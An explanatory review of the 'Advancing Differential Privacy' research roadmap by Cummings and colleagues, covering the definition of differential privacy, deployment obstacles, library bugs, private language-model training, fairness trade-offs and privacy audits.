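# "Advancing Differential Privacy" by Cummings et al.: a roadmap for deployment

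## What is the paper, who wrote it, and what does differential privacy guarantee?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person in the data behind it. Organisations usually meet the limit by adding random noise. For example, a hospital with 412 patients on a register might publish a count of 409 or 415, so that readers cannot tell with confidence whether a particular patient is on the register. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition in 2006. The US Census Bureau, Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and LinkedIn have since used it, but it has not become standard practice among institutions that hold sensitive data.

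*Advancing Differential Privacy*, by Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024), is a review article about that gap. It examines what hinders institutions that adopt DP or try to, how to ease those difficulties, and what new problems to expect once the technology is mature and more organisations use it. It surveys existing methods and lists enough open problems to serve as a research agenda.

### From workshop to journal

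The paper began as a record of a July 2022 workshop, "Differential Privacy (DP): Challenges Towards the Next Frontier", which brought together experts from industry, universities and the public sector. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2023) released the write-up in April 2023 as *Challenges towards the Next Frontier in Privacy* and described it as the only public summary of the workshop's conversations. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published a version revised after comments from two anonymous referees, under the present title, on 16 January 2024. Parts of the discussion are dated, as the language models in its examples of private fine-tuning are BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all from 2018 and 2019.

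The paper lists its 24 authors alphabetically, so the usual citation, "Cummings et al.", doesn't mean that Rachel Cummings led it. Columbia University's page *Rachel Cummings* describes her as an associate professor working mainly on data privacy. The 2023 version gave five other people as contacts for correspondence: Andreas Terzis, Abhradeep Thakurta and Shuang Song of Google, Milan Shen of Meta, and Roxana Geambasu of Columbia. According to a note in that version, the authors are people who made significant edits to the final draft and added themselves to the list.

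Thirteen of the paper's 24 authors listed a company affiliation: eight Google, two Meta, and one each LinkedIn, Microsoft and Tumult Labs. The first four companies deploy DP in their own products. Desfontaines described Tumult Labs as a startup trying to make DP something that everybody uses. The other authors worked at universities. None listed a government affiliation, although public-sector experts attended the workshop. The acknowledgments name 34 more participants.

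So the authors know deployment from the inside, and more than half of them worked for firms with a stake in it, though they declare no financial or other interests. They still criticize their employers' field, writing that many large deployments have ended up with "privacy loss parameters that provide little if any meaningful ...". They say the text gives their collective views and not the personal opinions of any individual, so it is unsafe to attribute a particular recommendation to Cummings or to Google.

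### The definition

Let M be a program that takes a dataset and returns a partly random output. Researchers call such a program a mechanism. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs.

D′ is D with one person added, removed or changed. S can be any outcome, such as "the published count is above 410". The probabilities come only from the randomness inside M, since the data are fixed. The number e is about 2.718, and epsilon (ε) bounds the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.72, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, so smaller ε means stronger protection. The condition also holds with D and D′ exchanged, so one person's data can lower the probability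 of any outcome by at most the same factor.

Delta (δ) is a small additive allowance. It is often described as the chance that the ε bound fails, which is roughly right, though Desfontaines, in *The privacy loss random variable*, calls a similar description a shortcut that is sometimes inaccurate. In practice, δ must be tiny. A program that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record satisfies the formula with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it always exposes someone completely. Practitioners therefore commonly set δ well below 1/n, as Cummings and colleagues note.

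Differential privacy is a property of the program, and its guarantee doesn't depend on what an observer already knows. It holds even against someone who knows every record in the data but one.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain diagnosis. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. That maximum change is the sensitivity of the result, and it determines how much noise the hospital needs to add.

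The standard choice for a count is Laplace noise, which comes from a symmetrical, sharply peaked distribution. The distribution's height at distance x from the centre falls off as e^(−x/b), where b is the scale. One patient can move the centre by at most 1, which changes the height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b). The definition (with δ = 0) allows a factor of e^ε, so the hospital sets b = 1/ε. This gives a scale of 1 at ε = 1 and 10 at ε = 0.1. For other results, the scale is the sensitivity divided by ε.

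Suppose an observer knows every record except one and thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that the data includes one more patient with the diagnosis. By Bayes' rule, seeing the published count multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition, which is at most e^ε. At ε = 1, the odds rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73%. At ε = 10, they can reach about 22,000 to 1.

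| ε | Laplace scale for a count | 95% of noise falls within | Observer starting at 50% can reach | Observer starting at 10% can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | ±30 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 1 | ±3 | 73% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1 | ±0.3 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

The table also shows how much error the protection adds. An error of 30 hardly matters in a national total but makes a count of 40 cases in a small town useless.

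These ceilings are worst cases, but they can occur often. If the patient is in the data, this observer reaches the full 73% in half of all releases that use Laplace noise at ε = 1. Values of ε between 1 and 10 also warrant caution. Desfontaines calculates in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* that at ε = 5 an attacker can go from 10% to 94% certainty.

All of these figures assume δ = 0. When δ is small and positive, there is still a limit on what an observer can infer. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, described this limit precisely for an observer using Bayes' rule and showed that both forms of the definition satisfy it.

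### How losses add up

Organisations rarely publish only one number. The composition rule gives the combined ε for several releases, and in its simplest form the individual values of ε are added. Desfontaines proves this for two programs that draw their noise independently. The probability of seeing a given pair of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. Each probability can change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the product can change by a factor of at most e^(2ε).

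Ten releases at ε = 1 can add up to ε = 10, which raises the 73% ceiling to 99.995%. For example, if the hospital publishes the same count ten times with fresh noise, an observer can average the ten figures and shrink the typical error from about 1.4 to 0.45. The observer can then fairly easily distinguish two counts that differ by one. Adding the ε values gives a safe upper limit on the total, and more careful accounting can often prove a lower one in exchange for a small δ.

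The privacy budget is the total privacy loss that an organisation allows. Every release from the sensitive data uses some of the budget. Further work on a published result, such as rounding the hospital's noisy count or drawing a chart from it, uses none as long as nobody goes back to the raw data.

### Who adds the noise, and what it protects

The hospital example uses the central model, in which a trusted collector holds the raw data and adds noise to the results. In the local model, each person adds noise to their data before it is collected, so nobody has to trust the collector.

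Randomised response, a survey method older than DP, illustrates the local model. Desfontaines describes a survey about illegal drugs in which each respondent secretly flips a coin. Respondents who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user answers yes 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time, a ratio of 3, which corresponds to ε ≈ 1.1. If 400 of 1,000 people answer yes, about 250 of those answers come from the second flip. The other 150 come from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so an estimated 30% of respondents, or 300 people, use drugs.

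This makes the estimate less accurate. Its standard deviation is about 27 people, compared with about 1.3 if a trusted collector added Laplace noise to the true count at the same ε. Two organisations can therefore both advertise DP at ε = 1.1 even though one sees everybody's true answers and the other sees only answers it can't rely on.

The unit of privacy matters as much as ε, because ε can't be interpreted without it. The unit is the data by which D and D′ differ, such as one record, one visit to a website, or everything one person contributed. If a company protects single records at ε = 1 and a customer has twenty of them, the guarantee for the customer as a whole may be as weak as ε = 20, which is almost no protection.

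### Training models, auditing them, and some vocabulary

Machine learning needs a more elaborate procedure, because a model has no single count to add noise to. The usual method is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent takes a batch of training examples, computes the direction in which each one would move the model's parameters (its gradient), and moves the parameters a small step in the average direction. DP-SGD also clips each example's gradient to a maximum length before averaging, which limits that example's effect on the step, and adds noise scaled to that maximum. Clipping bounds the sensitivity much as capping incomes at $200,000 does before summing them. Each step uses the data again, so the total privacy loss depends on composition over the whole training run.

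The ε from such an analysis is a proven upper limit on leakage, but code with a bug may leak more. A privacy audit looks for a lower limit. Cummings and colleagues distinguish audits from attacks by intent, since an adversary attacks a system to learn private information, whereas its designers audit it to find out how much it leaks. Most audits simulate attacks, and a successful one shows that the system leaks at least a certain amount, but a failed one doesn't rule out that a better attack would succeed.

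In "Advancing Differential Privacy", a "user" is a person whose data need protection, and an "adopter" is an organisation or developer that uses DP. The distinction is useful, although a passage on software design departs from it by calling developers and data analysts "end-users".

In US official statistics, a broader term is "noise infusion", which the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) defines as adding random changes to data values. The term covers DP, older techniques such as record swapping, and synthetic data. Since 4 June 2026, a Department of Commerce order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), has barred the bureau from using noise infusion in new statistical products.

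### What the guarantee leaves out

DP limits what an observer can learn *because* a person's data went into a computation, but the observer can still learn about that person in other ways. If a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about every smoker, including those who weren't in the study. Cummings and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that DP is not designed to prevent. In property inference, the attacker learns statistical facts about a whole dataset, and in attribute inference, the attacker uses a model to guess a sensitive trait from harmless ones. People may find such guesses creepy, but a correct guess does not show that the DP guarantee has failed.

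DP also does not determine where an organisation stores data, who may see the raw records or whether people agreed to the collection. A company could publish statistics with strong privacy protection (ε = 0.1) and still leave the underlying database open to all its staff.

### The paper's four parts

The first section after the introduction covers infrastructure. Cummings et al. describe six difficulties they have met in deploying DP, set out what good software should offer, and propose research on topics including benchmarks, default settings and budget tracking.

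The longest part is about the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, which the field calls the privacy-utility trade-off. It covers the use of public data, algorithms that add less noise when the data are well behaved, the larger errors that noise can cause for small groups, and the theoretical limits on what any private algorithm can achieve.

The part on attacks and auditing covers how designers should interpret a simulated attack, whether they can base decisions on one, and how to audit systems that companies retrain every day.

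The last part is about communication. It discusses DP alongside other protections, chiefly data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more data than a task requires. It then covers how experts should explain ε and the rest of the guarantee to the people whose data are used, and to the engineers, data curators, executives, lawyers and policymakers who decide whether to use DP.

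## What does the paper say stops organisations from using differential privacy?

Cummings and colleagues list six obstacles they have met while deploying differential privacy. Most concern what people must know, decide or explain, and only one is about computing power.

### The six obstacles

An organisation first has to work out whether DP suits its problem. Specialists know the common uses (publishing statistics, answering trusted analysts' queries, training models and collecting usage data from devices), but managers and developers often don't know how these differ or which tasks DP rules out. One such task is outlier detection. A bank looking for a single fraudulent account needs an output that depends heavily on that account, which DP prevents. Contact tracing in a pandemic has a similar problem because it needs individuals' precise locations.

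Many organisations also believe that deleting names and other identifiers already protects privacy. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, builds on the same belief. But harmless-looking statistics can reveal a person's record. If a firm publishes its total payroll for ten employees in May and for the remaining nine in June, and nobody's pay has changed, anyone can subtract one total from the other to get the leaver's salary. Advocates of DP have to demonstrate such risks because they are asking the organisation to accept less accurate data. Cummings and colleagues suggest simulating attacks and pointing to data that an organisation could not share at all without DP.

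The third obstacle is deciding whom to trust. Under the central model, an employee could misuse the raw data or a government could demand them. The local model avoids these risks but requires more noise.

Noise also produces results that look like mistakes. At ε = 1, a town with one case of a disease gets a negative count about 18% of the time. Replacing negative counts with zero makes totals too high. Near and Darais (2023) plotted this bias for different values of ε in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppose 1,000 towns have no cases and each count gets noise at ε = 1. The positive and negative errors mostly cancel, so the total is usually within 90 of zero. If the publisher sets the negative counts to zero, the total is about 500.

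The extra computing that differential privacy requires matters most in machine learning. In ordinary training, a graphics processor (GPU) handles a whole batch of examples together and produces only their combined gradient. DP-SGD, a differentially private training method, has to limit each example's gradient before averaging, so it needs each gradient separately. For a model with 100 million parameters, one gradient takes up about 0.4 gigabytes, and a batch of 256 separate gradients takes up about 100 gigabytes. Processing the examples one at a time saves memory but leaves most of the GPU idle. Workarounds, such as computing each gradient's length without storing the gradient, take extra work and expertise.

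The last obstacle is that analysts have to explore data they aren't allowed to look at. They usually begin by reading a few rows to find odd codes and missing values. DP can't show them a row, because it can reveal only what many people have in common. Analysts limited to DP queries need to know the data to choose useful queries, but every exploratory query uses some of the privacy budget. Sarathy, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Look at the Data!*, studied an interface called DP Creator and found that its constraints conflicted with basic practices of data science. DP software could help by generating synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the real ones, but Cummings and colleagues consider the problem largely unaddressed.

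### What better tools would do

The paper's requirements for software follow from these obstacles. Developers should be able to get a first result without learning the mathematics or choosing a type of noise. The software should handle datasets too large for one machine and support several units of privacy. Everything the guarantee depends on should be open source, so that outsiders can check it. Openness alone may not win trust, though. Song, Sarathy and colleagues (2024), in *I inherently just trust that it works*, interviewed five library developers, watched 17 analysts use DP libraries, and found that trust also depended on usability, clear documentation and institutional backing.

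The code must also be secure, because a small bug can undo the guarantee. For example, computers store decimals with limited precision, so adding noise to 10 can produce values that adding noise to 11 never can. An observer who sees such a value can rule out 11 as the true value. Cummings and colleagues want systematic code reviews, tests and regular audits. They also want the code that adds noise separated from the code that totals the privacy loss, so reviewers can check the program and the mathematical proof independently.

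They then ask researchers for work that would make such tools possible. Benchmarks should cover budget management and different units of privacy, which the usual tutorials leave out, and error measures should match what practitioners care about. Automatic settings would spare adopters decisions such as where to cap incomes before summing them. Automating that choice is hard because the best cap depends on the incomes. A program that sets the cap directly from the raw data leaks information, so a private method has to use some of the privacy budget to find it.

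Budget tracking gets complicated when several analysts share a dataset. Suppose a data curator allows eight analysts a total of ε = 4. An equal split gives each 0.5, but the curator could give more to important projects or to analysts under closer supervision. Analysts may also work at the same time, or decide how much to spend on the next query after seeing the last answer, but most accounting methods assume budgets are fixed in advance. According to *Lessons Learned* (2022), a survey of DP in industry, most tools only counted the budget spent. A few, including OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, blocked new queries once the budget ran out.

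### One record or one person

A privacy guarantee for single records weakens quickly as a person's number of records grows. Suppose a clinic publishes its total number of visits and protects each visit at ε = 0.5. Removing a patient who came 50 times means removing 50 records, so the guarantee for that patient is only ε = 25. At that level, the probability of a given published result could differ by a factor of up to about 72 billion depending on whether the patient's data is included.

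This can easily happen. At ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2 and stays within ±6 in 95% of releases. The patient's visits change the count by 50, so anyone who knows about all the other visits can see whether the patient is in the data. To protect the whole patient at ε = 0.5, the clinic would need a scale of 100, with errors of up to about ±300. Alternatively, it could count at most five visits per patient, a limit known as a contribution bound. The errors would then stay within about ±30, but the total would leave out every visit after a patient's fifth.

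A positive δ makes the conversion worse. The same 50 steps multiply δ by about 111 billion, so even a δ of one in ten billion rises above 1, where the formula no longer guarantees any privacy.

Companies sometimes choose a unit of protection larger than a single record but smaller than all of a person's data. According to a post in NIST's *Differential Privacy* blog series, systems at Apple and Google protected everything one person reported in a day. That is far better than protecting single reports, but the privacy losses still add up for someone who uses the product for months.

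### Do large values of ε protect anyone?

Cummings and colleagues' harshest judgement is that many large deployments give people hardly any meaningful privacy. They name no such deployment and give no figures. The support for the claim is mathematical, because at ε = 10 the guarantee rules out almost nothing. But they acknowledge that the real protection may be significantly better than anyone can currently prove, and that simulated attacks can help to assess it.

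Near and Darais took a more relaxed view in the older NIST blog post. They called values below 5 conservative and said that values from 5 to 20 also give robust protection in a variety of settings. They thought values above 20 might be meaningful in some contexts too, though this needed more experience. Their evidence was that nobody had successfully attacked any of the deployed systems they listed, while attackers had repeatedly broken systems that relied on removing identifiers.

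That track record is weak evidence. The post doesn't say how many capable people had tried an attack, and a successful attacker may have good reason to keep quiet. An organisation that defends a large ε this way is relying on the same kind of reassurance as organisations that deleted names and felt safe until somebody broke their systems.

A better argument for some large values of ε is that particular facts can have much stronger protection than the total guarantees. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) develops this point for the 2020 US Census. As a simplified example, suppose an agency publishes 40 tables at ε = 0.5 each, for a total of 20, and only two of them use people's race. Someone who knows everything about a person except their race can learn about it only from those two tables, so the limit for that inference is ε = 1. This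 argument requires a detailed analysis of each release, and it doesn't help a company that publishes only a large total ε.

The paper is therefore right that a large ε alone proves very little, but the paper has not shown that the people in those datasets were exposed. Finding out whether they were would require evidence about attacks. In March 2024, Rachel Cummings and five other researchers told NIST that there was no established consensus on the meaning of ε (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024, *Comment on "NIST SP 800-226"*). They asked for guidance on translating ε into an attacker's chance of success, and warned that organisations might otherwise use DP to "privacy wash" their systems.

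### What developers get wrong

Recent studies show the software obstacles more clearly than the paper could. In *Usability Issues in Differential Privacy Libraries* (2026), Mahankali and Hallett sorted 2,021 problem reports and questions posted on GitHub about five libraries. The largest category, at 31.5%, was incorrect use of a library's functions. Only 0.9% were about setting ε and other privacy parameters.

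The share of incorrect use depends on PySyft, a general-purpose framework that supplied 69% of the posts. Without it, the share falls to 16%, below general questions about how to use a library (19%). Mahankali and Hallett also warn that people tend to use GitHub for specific faults and take conceptual questions elsewhere, so the 0.9% doesn't show that developers find parameters easy.

A small experiment suggests that people can complete an analysis with a graphical tool and still get important privacy settings wrong. In *Can Graphical Tools Help Analysts Implement Differential Privacy?* (2026), Dibia, Lu and colleagues gave 18 people DP Wizard, a tool that takes users through a series of screens and then writes the code. Twelve were non-experts, mostly graduate students in computer science and data science. Participants analysed a week of restaurant visits with a total privacy budget of ε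 = 1. All 18 completed the tasks, but only five correctly set the contribution bound, which determines whether the privacy guarantee covers a single visit or all of a person's visits. Only two considered the effect of making several releases. Fourteen felt confident about changing the generated code, but only four could tell whether their changed analysis was correct.

Experts make mistakes too. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their method runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers and feeding the noisy results of the first run into the second. Steps that should not depend on the raw data should then give identical results, so any difference there reveals a leak. The method also checks whether the inputs to each noise step differ by more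 than the declared sensitivity.

Most of the errors were in the code surrounding the step that adds noise. IBM's Diffprivlib built its list of possible categories from the data, so its output could reveal that a rare diagnosis occurred even if only one person had it. MOSTLY AI's synthetic-data program could use its privacy budget twice on one column but report only one use. Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, used the exact number of training examples, which can be private. Cebere had reported a similar problem in 2022 that was still present.

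This is awkward for the roadmap, because Cummings and colleagues had named Diffprivlib and Opacus, along with Google's library and OpenDP, as examples of expert-vetted libraries that engineers could build on. Cebere and colleagues found no violations in the parts of Google's library and OpenDP that they tested. They stopped at the first bug in each program, so there may be more, and where they found none, the result applies only to the datasets they tried. They still recommend established libraries over home-made code, particularly OpenDP and Tumult Analytics. Desfontaines, one of Cebere's co-authors, helped write Tumult Analytics, which the audit did not cover.

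### Which obstacles have shrunk

Getting started with differential privacy (DP) has become much easier. *DPCheatSheet* (2025) points out that many organisations, especially startups, can't afford a DP specialist. Their developers can now ask a large language model instead. In *Observations on LLMs for privacy work*, Desfontaines reports that these models give roughly sound design advice and let non-experts build a prototype before they pay for help. But the privacy-critical code the models write without close supervision is always flawed, and they test changes by running them, which rarely catches privacy errors. Desfontaines calls this evidence anecdotal and reviews such projects for a living.

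Desfontaines finds that language models have made re-identification much cheaper, so the risks of merely removing names should also be easier to demonstrate. Computing cost has fallen for some users. Singapore's government, in *Tools, Performance & Deployment*, recommends running DP on managed Spark, a rented service that spreads work over many machines. In one of Desfontaines's projects, a language model rewrote slow training code to run faster. This code was outside the part that protected privacy, so mistakes in it could not cause a leak.

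Exploring private data remains difficult. Five of the 18 people in the DP Wizard study opened the private dataset and looked at it. Noise is also still hard to explain. For *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) wrote documentation for two sets of Wikipedia page-view figures, one protected by rounding and the other by DP, and watched 15 people work with them. The DP figures were more useful for analysis, and several participants wrongly concluded from this that they were less private.

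## What research does the paper call for, and how much has been done?

Differential privacy (DP) causes a loss of accuracy that better software doesn't remove, and much of the research that Cummings and colleagues call for is about reducing that loss.

### Starting from public data

Suppose a hospital wants a model that suggests diagnoses from patients' descriptions of their symptoms. A model trained from scratch with DP has to learn grammar, which isn't private, through the same noise as the private details about patients. The hospital could instead take a model already trained on public text (pretraining) and adapt it to the patients' records (fine-tuning) with DP-SGD, the noisy training method. Only the fine-tuning uses any of the patients' privacy budget.

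Pretraining can greatly improve a private model's accuracy. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) compares results on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The best private models without pretraining got about 39% right at ε = 8. A model pretrained on 4 billion web images got 86.8% right at ε = 1, about as good as the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone.

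Developers can also use public data to choose settings such as the learning rate. Testing settings on the private data adds to the privacy loss, but Cummings and colleagues note that most research papers count only the loss from the final training run.

"Advancing Differential Privacy" warns, however, that data anyone can download may not be safe to treat as public. People may have posted it for one particular purpose, or someone else may have posted it without their consent. Tramèr and colleagues, including roadmap co-author Gautam Kamath, argue this point forcefully. A model can memorise someone's contact details during pretraining, and private fine-tuning won't remove them. If a model described as "private" then leaks those details, the developer can only explain to that person that it didn't count them as data worth protecting.

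Published results probably also overstate how well the method works. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and then fine-tune privately on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. ImageNet contains all ten classes, so the model can recognise a cat before any private learning starts. Medical records look much less like the web. Tramèr and colleagues cite a large image model, trained on web data, that scored 59.6% on a medical test without fine-tuning, barely better than guessing. They also point out that the models that gain most from pretraining are often too large for a phone, so people have to send their private data to a company's servers to use them. The roadmap's list of pitfalls doesn't include this problem.

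Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining data ended. The models then wrote articles on the same topics, and another language model checked each claim against the real article. On AI topics, which were mostly new to GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning reached 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model gained nothing at the stricter setting. Private fine-tuning did not significantly damage what GPT-J already knew. This suggests the method works best when the public data already contains most of what the model needs.

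*Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies differential privacy when fine-tuning a code-completion model. The guarantee covers the private code used in fine-tuning, but not the code used in earlier training.

### Language models trained privately from the start

If pretraining also uses DP, nobody has to decide which web pages are public. Google did this with VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model, Gemma 2 (a token is a word or part of one).

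DP-SGD needs the same amount of noise in each step regardless of batch size, so larger batches dilute the noise. Each of VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of text. In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without DP.

The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker than ε = 2 may suggest. Google split long documents into several sequences and could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each sequence separately. By simple addition, a passage that appears in seven sequences has only ε = 14, which allows it to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 1.2 million. A person discussed on hundreds of web pages has no meaningful guarantee. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting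 each user would be better where developers know whose data is whose, but web text rarely comes with that information.

Google says the model is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. The table compares it with Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, from 2019. The last two rows come from Ramesh and colleagues' test of factual claims.

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
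|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims in articles about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Claims in articles about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The science row is the most surprising because GPT-2 and VaultGemma did about equally well, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles and GPT-2 predates them.

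Some of these gaps in knowledge are intentional. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence. But language models tend to make up answers when asked about facts they haven't learned. Ramesh and colleagues also trained the original small version of GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, the model didn't learn even facts that appeared that often. The experiment used only 30 facts, so these thresholds may not apply to a model trained on trillions of tokens.

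The paper's question about public data is partly answered. VaultGemma shows that a developer can train a working language model while applying DP to all of its training text, but the model loses a lot of accuracy. Most developers will therefore keep using public data, and they still have to judge which data counts as public.

### Adding less noise when the data allow it

Standard noise must be large enough for the worst possible dataset, even if the real one looks nothing like it. For example, the median of 101 salaries between 0 and 1,000,000 is the 51st salary in order. If 51 people earn nothing and 50 earn 1,000,000, the median is 0, but changing one of the zeros to 1,000,000 raises it to 1,000,000. The sensitivity is therefore the full range, and at ε = 2 the noise has a scale of 500,000, which makes the result useless.

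Now suppose the real salaries are 100 apart, running from 35,000 to 45,000. Changing one record can move the median from 40,000 no further than the next value, 39,900 or 40,100. The local sensitivity is the most that changing one record can alter the result for the actual dataset, which here is 100.

If the program scaled the noise to 100, the amount of noise would give information away. For example, with 52 zeros and 49 values of one million, no single change moves the median, so the program would add no noise and publish exactly 0. If one of those zeros were a million, the local sensitivity would be 1,000,000 and the program would almost certainly publish something else, so readers could easily tell the two datasets apart.

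Propose-test-release, which Dwork and Lei published in 2009, avoids this leak:

1. **Propose.** The analyst picks a limit for the local sensitivity without looking at the data, say 2,000.
2. **Test.** The program finds the smallest number of salaries that somebody would have to change to push the local sensitivity above 2,000. Here the answer is 20, because moving 20 neighbouring salaries out of the way leaves a gap of 2,100 next to the median. One person's record can alter this number by at most 1, so the program adds Laplace noise of scale 1, at a cost of ε = 1. It then checks whether the noisy number exceeds ln(1/δ), which is about 13.8 for a δ of one in a million.
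3. **Release.** If the test passes, the program publishes the median with noise of scale 2,000, at a cost of another ε = 1. If the test fails, it publishes no median.

The test passes about 99.9% of the time in this example. If the proposed limit had been wrong for the data, the number would have been 0, and noise would raise it above 13.8 less than once in a million runs. The whole procedure satisfies DP with ε = 2 and δ of one in a million. The noise stays within about ±6,000 in 95% of releases, compared with ±1,500,000 for the standard method at the same ε. A limit of 1,000 would halve the noise, but the test would fail about 99% of the time, because changing ten salaries is enough to make that limit wrong.

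For a median, sorting the salaries makes the test easy to compute. Many other statistics have no such shortcut, and the program has to search every dataset it can reach by changing one record, then two, and so on. There are about 670 billion billion ways to choose 20 records out of 101, even before the program tries new values for them. Cummings and colleagues add that the running time often grows exponentially with the number of variables. They cite faster methods for particular problems, including a 2023 advance in estimating the averages of several variables at once.

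Some versions of DP-SGD also adapt to the data, for example by adjusting the maximum gradient length during training. But when Ramesh and colleagues tried an algorithm that allocates noise adaptively, it did not reduce the false claims. Cummings and colleagues call the design of data-adaptive algorithms an art that requires new work for each case. Their question has been answered for simple statistics such as medians, but building the general-purpose tools they hoped for remains an open problem.

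### Why small groups lose more accuracy

The same noise distorts a small group's results more than a large group's, in trained models as well as in published counts. Suppose a training batch contains 990 people from a large group and 10 from a small one. If DP-SGD clips each person's gradient to a length of at most 1, the large group's gradients can add up to a length of 990, and the small group's to at most 10. Noise with a typical size of 10 hardly affects the larger sum but can obscure the smaller one. Clipping may add to the problem, because a model often fits unusual examples badly, which gives them long gradients, and clipping shortens long gradients the most.

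In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) studied programs that sort people into two classes, such as applicants who get a loan and those who don't. One standard of fairness, equal opportunity, requires a lender to approve the same share of good borrowers in every group. The paper claimed that no differentially private learning algorithm with δ = 0 can guarantee exact equal opportunity and still be more accurate than giving everybody the same answer.

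In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal found a gap in the proof and proved a stronger result, which also rules out a guarantee of approximate fairness. With δ = 0, the probability of producing a given decision rule from one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability of producing it from a neighbouring dataset, so a rule that is possible for one is possible for the other. A chain of neighbours connects any two datasets, so the algorithm could produce any of its rules for any population, and each rule must be fair for all of them. Only rules that treat everybody alike meet this requirement, because if a rule rejects someone in one group and accepts someone in another, Agarwal can construct a population in which the rejected people are nearly all good borrowers and the accepted ones nearly all bad.

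The theorem applies only when δ is exactly zero and fairness is certain. With a small positive δ, an algorithm may occasionally produce a rule from one dataset that it would never produce from a neighbouring one, so the proof no longer works. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, designed two private algorithms that satisfy a stricter fairness standard. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) explains that these algorithms don't contradict the theorem because they allow a positive δ. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues also gave an efficient private algorithm that is approximately fair with high probability.

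Fairness can conflict with accuracy even without privacy. In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) showed that for some populations equal opportunity alone rules out any useful accuracy. If one of their examples is recast as loan decisions, approving everybody is correct 65% of the time. Rejecting the riskiest of four types of applicant raises this to about 69%, but it turns away 64% of the good borrowers in one group and none in the other. No rule that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than approving everybody.

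Research has mostly answered the theoretical part of the paper's question, but only partly answered the practical part. In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) found that accepting lower overall accuracy can allow good fairness even under strict privacy. An organisation then has to decide how much accuracy to give up and who should benefit.

### What an audit can prove

Many privacy audits measure how well a test distinguishes records that were in the training data (members) from records that weren't (non-members). The auditor runs the test on both kinds and compares how often it flags each kind as members. Under DP, the rate for members can be at most e^ε times the rate for non-members, plus δ.

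Suppose the test flags 20% of members and 1% of non-members. With δ = 0 and no sampling error, e^ε must be at least 20, so ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3. If the designers claimed ε = 2, their proof or their code must contain a mistake.

If the test had flagged 1% of both members and non-members, the auditor would have learned only that ε is at least 0, which is true of every system. A better test might still have flagged half of the members.

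Real audits also have to allow for chance. *SnapAudit* (2025) audits language models that receive private examples in their prompts. It uses a cautiously low estimate of the detection rate and a cautiously high one of the false-alarm rate. If the 20% and 1% each came from 1,000 independent tests, using 95% limits on the two rates would lower the floor from 3 to about 2.4.

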